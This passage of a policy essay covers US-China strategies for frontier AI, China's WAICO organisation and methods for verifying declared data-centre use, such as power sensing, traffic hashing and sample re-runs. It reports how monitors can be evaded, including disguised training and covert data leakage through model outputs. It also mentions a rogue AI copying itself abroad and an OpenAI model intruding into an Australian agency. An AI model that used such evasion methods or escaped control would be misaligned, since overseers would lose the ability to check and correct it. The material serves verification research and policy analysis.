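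Everyone would notice a power cut, however, while the automation of research is gradual and harder to notice. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026. Under the 2025 definition, the company had not crossed the line as long as people were still directing the work, but a nervous foreign government might act before they stopped.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals' progress is harder to see than the deterrence proposal assumes. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether the AI inside is serving customers or designing its successor. A government could therefore miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believes there has been one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's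 AI development and had enough ability to sabotage it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden advances are dangerous, but say these dangers would be present in any race to superintelligence. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals. They argue that MAIM gives structure to a conflict that would otherwise be chaotic. This is a fair reply if governments are going to threaten sabotage anyway. But if most governments do not yet see rival AI projects as a threat to their survival, publicising the doctrine could help create the danger it is meant to manage.

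Past sabotage campaigns are weak precedents because none involved two nuclear powers able to strike each other's industry. Sabotage of the German nuclear programme took place during a world war, and operations against Iran and North Korea had much weaker targets. *Against racing to AGI* warns that technology could also change the balance. If AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and a government would have to choose between open war and doing nothing.

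### Room for agreement

The two strategies conflict with each other more than most of their supporters acknowledge.

| | Keeping the lead | Relying on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| A two-year American lead | The goal | A reason for rivals to consider sabotage |
| Security at AI companies | As tight as possible | Loose enough for rival states to get through |
| Information about one's own projects | Kept secret | Partly shared, to prevent mistaken attacks |
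| Agreements that fit | Incident alerts now, perhaps limits later | Red lines and inspections |

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, that advantage would instead provoke aggression once China believed superintelligence was near. Deterrence requires that rival governments be able to disrupt each other's data centres, which may also leave those data centres exposed to criminals and terrorists.

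Both strategies leave room for some agreements. The Trump administration accepted an incident channel while resisting limits, and Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times. Limits are harder to agree on when a government is trying to keep its lead, because nobody has specified how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Without a finish line, a government can always find reasons to postpone negotiations until it is further ahead.

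Deterrence leads more directly to limits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the fear of sabotage would give wary governments a reason to allow the inspections that a halt would depend on. The MIRI treaty would also back inspections with the threat of force, but governments would agree on the rules first. Under MAIM, they might learn what their rivals won't tolerate only after one of them had attacked.

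Either path to an agreement would depend on the balance of power when talks began. Two countries at a similar level could each gain from mutual inspection, but a country that had fallen far behind might refuse it, since inspectors would confirm its weakness while the leader kept its advantage.

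## China's stated position and the case for rules made by all states

Chinese officials want all states to write the rules for AI together, through the United Nations and similar bodies, and they reject letting the country with a lead in AI set terms for the rest. They also want poorer countries to get access to the technology. Some people outside China argue for universal rules too, often for reasons that do not depend on trusting Beijing.

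### What Chinese leaders ask for

Xi set out China's position at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference in July, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He said AI must remain "always under human control", which would require laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also called for open-source development, a global framework that states adopt by consensus, and help for developing countries. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase that Chinese state media also use to criticise American restrictions on technology.

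Xi's offers to developing countries were concrete but small. China will provide 5,000 training places over five years, or about seven a year for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing states at the UN. It will also set up AI centres with six regional groupings and give 30 countries access to a warning system for dangerous weather. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarises a government plan from the same day, which encourages countries to build open-source communities together and calls for wider access to computing power. The free models that Chinese companies already release are probably more useful to most of these countries than the training places.

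Some of these aims conflict. Open-weight releases cannot be reversed, so a government that wants AI always under human control has a reason to keep the most capable models closed. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to keep supporting open source but to demand more testing before release. Beijing also opposes export controls, but a treaty that limited frontier AI would probably have to keep chips away from states that refused to join, as the MIRI draft does. Beijing would then have to accept the kind of chip restrictions it rejects when Washington imposes them.

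### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

China's proposals began as principles and have gradually become an institution. People's Daily Online (2026) lists the steps up to 2025. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese technical standards, describes the principles behind those steps in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

| Date | Step | Content |
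|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | States should respect national sovereignty in AI and develop it as a public good under the UN |
| 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution, then a Chinese action plan | Both concern help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment; the assembly adopted China's resolution by consensus |
| July 2025 | Proposal for a world AI organisation | Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai |
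| July 2026 | Agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 states signed |
| November 2026 | Ratification by China | The legislature approved the agreement |

Seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to Fudan University (2026). By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. SESEC names 37: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It also cites a Chinese estimate that they hold nearly half of the world's people. Based on recent population figures, the share appears to be about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The list does not include the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

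The agreement covers only civilian AI, and addressing the risks of AI is one of WAICO's four stated purposes. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, WAICO is to match countries that need AI with others that can supply it, train people, support open-source projects, bring national rules and technical standards closer together, and work with the UN. None of its listed functions involves inspecting data centres, limiting AI training or punishing members, so WAICO in its present form could not enforce a treaty on frontier AI.

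WAICO's Council makes the decisions and can meet only if two-thirds of the members attend. It tries for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would then be enough. China would have no veto, but as founder and host it will have influence that other members lack. Members can leave with a year's notice.

WAICO may start very small, because its founding agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that Chinese legislators voted for the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry said that China had been the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), so two more states still had to ratify. Magliveras worries that if WAICO starts with three members, a meeting of two could take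 decisions for a supposedly global body.

WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's support for the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) cites the Chinese business magazine Caixin, which described the project as an attempt to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Chinese officials reply that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. But the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls the organisation "independent", and the UN will not supervise it.

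### Two conditions for talks with Washington

On 30 August 2026, less than four weeks before Xi visited Washington, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for talks on AI. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account, Yuyuan Tantian, often signals official thinking. Such a post lets Beijing test a position that it can later disown.

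The first condition was that all the parties jointly draw a clear distinction between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition". Washington could not then call something a security threat simply because it helped Chinese companies catch up. The distinction would largely determine what the talks covered, but it is hard to draw for some of the most important cases, such as a model that finds flaws in software, which is a commercial product, a tool for defenders and a weapon.

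The second condition was that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The post singled out Anthropic. In a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress, the post called on Washington to investigate such companies, make them publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms" and submit them to outside audits. The complaint about identification seems to refer to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) repeats a warning from China's industry ministry that the tool could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent.

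The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and federal officials have restricted the release of some American models while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone. That reading is generous, because the audits the Center mentions, under an Illinois law, do not start until January 2028, and the Trump administration has kept its framework for vetting frontier models secret, so Chinese officials cannot see what it requires. Equal rules would also be demanding for China, where few leading developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

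The two governments set up their dialogue in September without announcing that Washington had met either condition, so the conditions were probably an opening negotiating position.

### What "control" means in Beijing

American and Chinese officials can both promise to keep AI under human control and mean different things by it. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has pointed out that people in China define "loss of control" in many ways. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term, as applied to AI, in Chinese writing. It distinguished between a system failing to follow set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to steer and manage it. A chatbot that criticised the Communist Party would be out of control in the first sense even if its operator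 could switch it off at once.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's July speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. Arcesati still doubts that this reference shows concern about alignment, because an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal dealt more broadly with preserving human judgement and power.

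Some people in Beijing apparently trust the state to handle a rogue AI system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the likely response as pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. This might work against a system in a Chinese data centre, but not against one that had copied itself to computers abroad.

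Other evidence suggests that Chinese officials take the danger more seriously. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the government warns in its AI safety framework that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, which is close to the American worry about automated AI research. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule by causing chaos across the country, and that Chinese leaders probably fear an American company in a hurry more than their own developers. This self-interest is a better basis for an agreement than sincerity because it does not depend on what Chinese leaders privately think about AI alignment.

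Yet when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. These reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer from Washington, particularly because Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls.

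### Doubts about China's motives

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links Beijing's new interest in safety to the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged, officials thought the risks were distant. Now that the models are near the frontier, China needs to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

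Schaefer sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies had little success, but thinks this offer is more attractive than most because many countries cannot afford the best American models. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity above its political preferences. Taiwan, for instance, is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones, and it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

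China's approach to governance also offers little to people who distrust their own governments. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that it puts sovereignty and state control first and makes no commitments on rights. Chinese AI models also extend the party's control of information to the countries that adopt them. Rules that all governments could accept might therefore protect governments better than citizens.

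Chinese writers suspect Washington of a similar ambition. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Bessent's plan to put American best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". Whatever each side's motives, other countries have reason to want a process that neither side runs.

### Why other states want a say

Countries bear some of the risks of AI developed elsewhere without having a say in them. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered the systems of an Australian agency that had no part in deciding how OpenAI tested its models. At the launch of WAICO, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

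Some of these countries could also determine whether an agreement succeeds. Asia Times (2026) reports that Washington has kept the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. To do this, Washington needed the Dutch government to withhold the export licence. The supply chain also depends on Taiwan's chip factories, on South Korean companies for most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and on Japanese companies for essential chemicals. If the United States and China agreed to track every new chip, these governments would have to do much of the tracking. None of them is on SESEC's list of WAICO members, which limits what that organisation could contribute.

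States are also more likely to resist rules they had no part in writing. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons demanded and won changes, including an article that commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature less than a year after those drafts, and almost every state eventually joined. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

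### What the multilateral bodies have produced

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members, who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, first met in July 2026. Magliveras points out that neither can make binding law, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The panel could still give governments a shared account of the risks. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990 and governments signed a climate convention two years later, although global emissions kept rising.

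The UN Security Council held a session on AI on 23 September 2026. It is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could enforce limits on frontier AI only if the two had already agreed.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, including to states outside Europe. It requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt national security and choose how to deal with private companies. It needs five ratifications to take effect. In August 2026, Magliveras reported that it had none and that fewer than half of the eligible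 states had signed.

Governments have dealt with military AI in a separate forum in Geneva. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

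### Whether universal forums are too slow and too weak

This record largely supports critics of universal forums. Governments took 13 years to agree to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than frontier AI. The Geneva forum works by consensus, so the countries with the most advanced weapons can delay or weaken any text.

Supporters answer that weak rules can still change behaviour. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, gives the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization. States must notify the organization when they depart from its standards, and almost all states have adopted them without the threat of sanctions. Aviation is an easy case because every country wants its aircraft to land abroad, whereas an AI developer that broke a limit on model size would gain an advantage over its rivals. The same blog notes that the UN's telecommunications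 agency can recommend standards but cannot compel anyone to follow them.

Another answer is for governments to cooperate domain by domain instead of first agreeing on broad principles. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) recommends this, drawing on 714 policy documents from the UN, NATO and other international bodies. This approach could produce results sooner, especially on technical standards, but limits on frontier development are among the hardest things to agree on.

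A small group can also write the rules and open them to everyone else. In September 1987, only 24 countries and the European Economic Community adopted and signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The limits took effect in 1989, and every UN member state later joined. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and members soon set up a fund to help developing countries comply. Access to chips and AI services could give states a similar reason to join an agreement on AI. But producers had found substitutes for many of the banned chemicals, while a government that gave up more capable AI would have no substitute for it.

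## Whether the use of declared data centres can be checked

Suppose an American company tells Chinese inspectors that it has a data centre with 100,000 H100s and uses it only to run finished models, not to train any. A halt or slowdown would depend on claims like this, and supporters and critics of limits disagree about whether anyone could check them.

The inspectors need evidence that would convince them even if the American government were helping the company to lie. The company needs to protect its model files, code and customers' data, since a rival that copied a frontier model would get it without paying to train it. Full access would satisfy the inspectors but expose everything the company wants to protect.

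Baker and colleagues require checks on whether the work declared for a site took place and whether the same chips did anything else. No single method is enough for both checks.

### Counting chips and confirming where they are

Inspectors can begin without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they visit the site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. On later visits they could check a random selection of serial numbers against a register. In both the MIRI treaty and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), international officials would track chips from the factory onwards.

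Chips could also report their location remotely. A server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

0.010 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away

A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but it cannot seem closer, so several servers in different places can narrow down its position without learning the exact address. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could have another device answer in its place, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

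### Recording traffic without reading it

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what the chips are being used for. One way is to record everything that enters and leaves the cluster. Customers' questions and the model's answers pass through a limited number of cables, but the host will not let foreign inspectors read this traffic.

A cryptographic hash avoids this problem. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produce the same string, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find other data that produce it. The host can send inspectors the hash of each record as the traffic passes and keep the record. If the inspectors later choose that record for checking, the host has to produce the original, and a secure facility hashes it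 again. A match shows that the host has not altered the record since sending the first hash.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a gateway device for this purpose. It would sit on every link between the cluster and the outside world, and only hashes would go to the inspectors. The two governments would not have to trust the same chip. Passive splitters in the optical cables would give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The host could then confirm that only hashes were leaving, and the inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the hashes.

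The device would also remove ways the host could hide messages, such as in unused fields in network traffic or the exact timing of each packet. Some fields have to contain unpredictable numbers for security. For these, each side would contribute random numbers and commit to them before seeing the other's, so neither could choose the result.

The gateway is still a design. Its inventors have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as fast. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites traffic at the higher speed, so closing this gap looks like an ordinary engineering problem.

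A harder problem is that the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and a host could use that variation to encode hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, where every chip is busy and the host controls every answer, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and by their account DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that does this for a frontier model with little loss of speed.

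Even a perfect gateway would not stop hidden training inside the building. It would make the trained model hard to get out, but the host could still use the model on site and send out only its most valuable answers, which might be very short.

### Making training impractical

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange huge amounts of data to stay in step, whereas a chip used to answer questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

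A rough calculation shows the difference. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 word fragments a second, and that each fragment takes about 200 bytes to send. A group of 128 chips would then need a connection of

128 × 2,000 × 200 bytes ≈ 51 megabytes a second

Now suppose the host tries to train a model of 100 billion numbers across several groups, at two bytes per number. Sending one full update through that connection would take

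200 gigabytes ÷ 51 megabytes a second ≈ 65 minutes

Chips in a normal training run exchange updates about once a second, so the hidden run would be thousands of times slower. Each group could still train a model by itself. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s would perform about 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 100 days. That is less than half the MIRI treaty's ceiling for new models, but four times its limit for further training of existing ones.

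This method suits the claim about the inference site unusually well. It needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, so a limit that works today may be too high in a few years.

### Re-running a random sample

A hash shows that the host has not changed a record, but the record may have been false from the start. To check, inspectors can repeat some of the work. At an inference site, they would take a customer's question, run it through the declared model and compare the answer with the recorded one. For a declared training run, they would pick two saved versions of the model and repeat the training between them.

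Inspectors and the host would need a computer that both trust. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and secure the chips, while the host guards the room around them and controls what leaves it. The computer can take in large amounts of secret data and output perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Customers might still object to having their conversations stored for checking.

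Inspectors do not need to repeat everything. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and they check *n* records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1% of records false and 300 checks, this gives

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. Detecting smaller violations takes more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

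The share of computing that inspectors should be able to detect depends on the size of the site. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, the 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One per cent of that is 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors would need only about 1,030 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a diversion as small as the MIRI ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the sampling itself is not the obstacle.

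The formula assumes that the host commits to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose. It also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If only half did, inspectors would need about twice as many checks. A host might also confine its false records to a few places that a random sample would probably miss, so Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take few resources and cover every part of a declared training run.

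Checks must also accept accurate records. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so repeating a computation on other equipment may not give exactly the recorded result. If one accurate record in 1,000 failed for this reason, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation. Inspectors could allow small differences, but allowing larger ones would make cheating easier.

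The most important assumption in sampling a data centre's records is that hidden work leaves false records. A host that trains a model in secret may record nothing, and sampling would then miss the work. Inspectors therefore have to know how much work the chips did in total and compare that with the amount declared.

### What the electricity supply reveals

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, which inspectors can measure with their own equipment, without trusting the host's software. Such physical signals may show what kind of work the chip is doing and roughly how much.

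There is encouraging evidence that measuring a chip's power use can show what kind of work it is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks. A program trained on these recordings could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stands out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power each time it updates the model's weights.

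They then disguised training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They tested the program on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three but not of that one. For three of the disguises, it still detected at least 99% of the training. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. But they developed that rule after finding the weakness, and a determined government would keep looking for new disguises.

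### The November test of declared work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a program to recognise the declared work and flag everything else, rather than to recognise forbidden training. With this approach, inspectors would not need to predict how a host might cheat.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work consisted of reading questions, writing answers and sitting idle. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

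That false-alarm rate would be too high for a large site. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour

The chip was also idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy chip. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips in sync. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a tiny model of 168 million parameters, so it could not test this approach.

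The results also depend on the recordings of declared work that teach the monitor what is normal. When Kimpson left one declared activity out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip did that activity, so inspectors would notice the mistake. Corrupted recordings were more dangerous because they gave no such warning. When training made up just 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the hidden training that was hardest to detect. Inspectors would have to supervise the original recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

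An alarm means only that the chip is doing something the host did not declare. In the experiment, the monitor reacted as strongly to ordinary scientific computing as to training, so an alarm would justify asking questions but would not prove a violation.

### Metering the whole site

Installing a sensor for every chip would take millions of devices worldwide. A meter on a building's main power supply would be much cheaper. During training, thousands of chips compute and then pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls with them. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because customers' requests arrive at random.

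Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated data. A meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

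If these results hold for real data centres, cheating would be possible but expensive, which may be enough to discourage it. But the researchers had no measurements from a working site, and they chose some features of the simulated inference themselves. Other kinds of computing with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter.

### How much work the meter could miss

Measuring the amount of work is harder than identifying its kind, because the energy used per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this energy on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Within a single number format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values the chip was multiplying. In a format that requires less energy, an operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

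Inspectors who see only the total have to allow for the most expensive honest work. If the declared work was actually as cheap as possible, the energy left over from each declared operation could pay for

(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Using both limits, the researchers calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed.

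| What inspectors know besides the power reading | Largest hidden share they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known chip speed | 34% |
| Also that any hidden work resembles the AI workloads in the experiment | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in a simpler number format can run faster than the declared work. It is a theoretical maximum, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to count operations. Re-running helps greatly, but only if inspectors know how fast the host's chips were running, and no method of checking that was ready for use in 2026. Without such a method, the share that can be hidden stays at around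 100%.

Even the best figure in the table, 5.9%, would be too loose for some agreements. Over 100 days, 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and 5.9% of that is about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, five times the MIRI ceiling. The same margin would be acceptable under a rule that only concerned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. Power metering is therefore more useful to supporters of pacing than to supporters of a strict halt.

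### Checks built into the chips

The chips could provide much more exact evidence. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it used to produce a model or an answer. It could also count its operations. H100s already have counters that do this, but the host's software reads them and could forge the results. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such built-in readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy, which fell to 43% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. Both figures depend on the readings being genuine.

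A secure version would need new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 such methods, includes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, but China would have to trust that an American company had built them honestly and that American engineers could not later defeat them. The industry's record is not reassuring, since Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD, according to Baker and colleagues. A hardware flaw may be fixable only by replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

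### Six layers and their gaps

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose combining them in six layers. Three are technical and three depend on people.

| Layer | What it adds | Its main gap | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | An exact record of what each chip did | The host may find a flaw and forge the record | Devices that the inspectors can examine and seal |
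| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips or out of the site | Work that sends little or nothing through the tapped cables | Power sensors |
| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | A check on declared work and an estimate of the total | Wide margins of error | Chip records and network taps |
| Whistleblowers | Warning of deliberate deception | Nobody may come forward | Technical records |
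| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between different accounts | Staff may lie well | Technical records and whistleblowers |
| Intelligence agencies | Evidence that does not need the host's help | Other countries may not trust it | Inspections that several countries can attend |

In the A100 experiment, combining re-running with power metering cut the unexplained share from 116% to 34% under the right conditions. The two methods complement each other because re-running can confirm declared work but cannot detect undeclared work, while a power meter measures the power used by all work but not how much the declared part should have used.

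The human layers also protect the technical ones. A host that wanted to tamper with sensors or design a secret flaw into a chip would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model names 287 contributors. But this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Adding layers of verification helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it in only 2.7% of cases. But a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply might defeat several layers at once, which could bring the figure much closer to 30%.

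The layers create risks for the host too. Researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic fields around chips, so a sensor that can recognise training might also pick up commercial secrets. Both sides would have to examine the sensors, seal them and limit what they could send out.

### When an honest declaration is not enough

Inspectors could confirm that a site runs only finished models and still miss its role in training a new one. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at practice tasks are inference. One site could generate these attempts and send them to another site, which would use them to train the next model. The first site's declaration would be true, even though the site did much of the computing for that training.

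The same applies to automated AI research. Inspectors could not use a power meter to distinguish AI agents writing code for a stronger model from agents doing a customer's accounts. They would have to examine what the model was working on, using recorded traffic and re-running computations, which would expose the information companies most want to hide. A rule against training is therefore easier to check than a rule against using AI to improve AI.

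### What is ready, and what would take years

| Method | State in late 2026 | Time and cost to make it usable |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, installing cameras | Ready | Little, but inspectors need physical access |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Already in use for business purposes | Little, but inspectors have to trust the company |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Uses mostly existing equipment | Small changes at each site |
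| A power meter for the whole site | Ready for rough estimates; recognition of training tested in simulation | Tests at real sites |
| A sensor for each chip | Tested on single chips | Millions of devices for full coverage |
| Gateway that hashes traffic | Design and software simulation | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration device |
| Separate secure processor attached to existing chips | Proposal | Under two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate |
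| Secure operation counters inside chips | No working prototype | 18 months to four years, then about four more years to spread |

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that governments could probably check compliance with many kinds of agreement, even at short notice. They judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but thought that access could replace technology, since inspectors who can walk through a building, look at code and question the staff have less need of a perfect sensor. Ansari is more pessimistic about hardware, and finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed.

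These judgements are consistent because governments could either check a great deal soon, if they were willing to expose their companies' secrets, or wait for technology that protects the secrets better. Secure counters would take between five and a half and eight years, the sum of the two stages in the table, so work that began in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. AI might speed up the design work, but it would do less to shorten the time owners take to replace their existing chips.

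Work on tools for these checks has received little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading family of designs in 2024, about the price of 137 H100 chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. With so little funding, the lack of finished tools is weak evidence that they cannot be built, though more money would not guarantee success.

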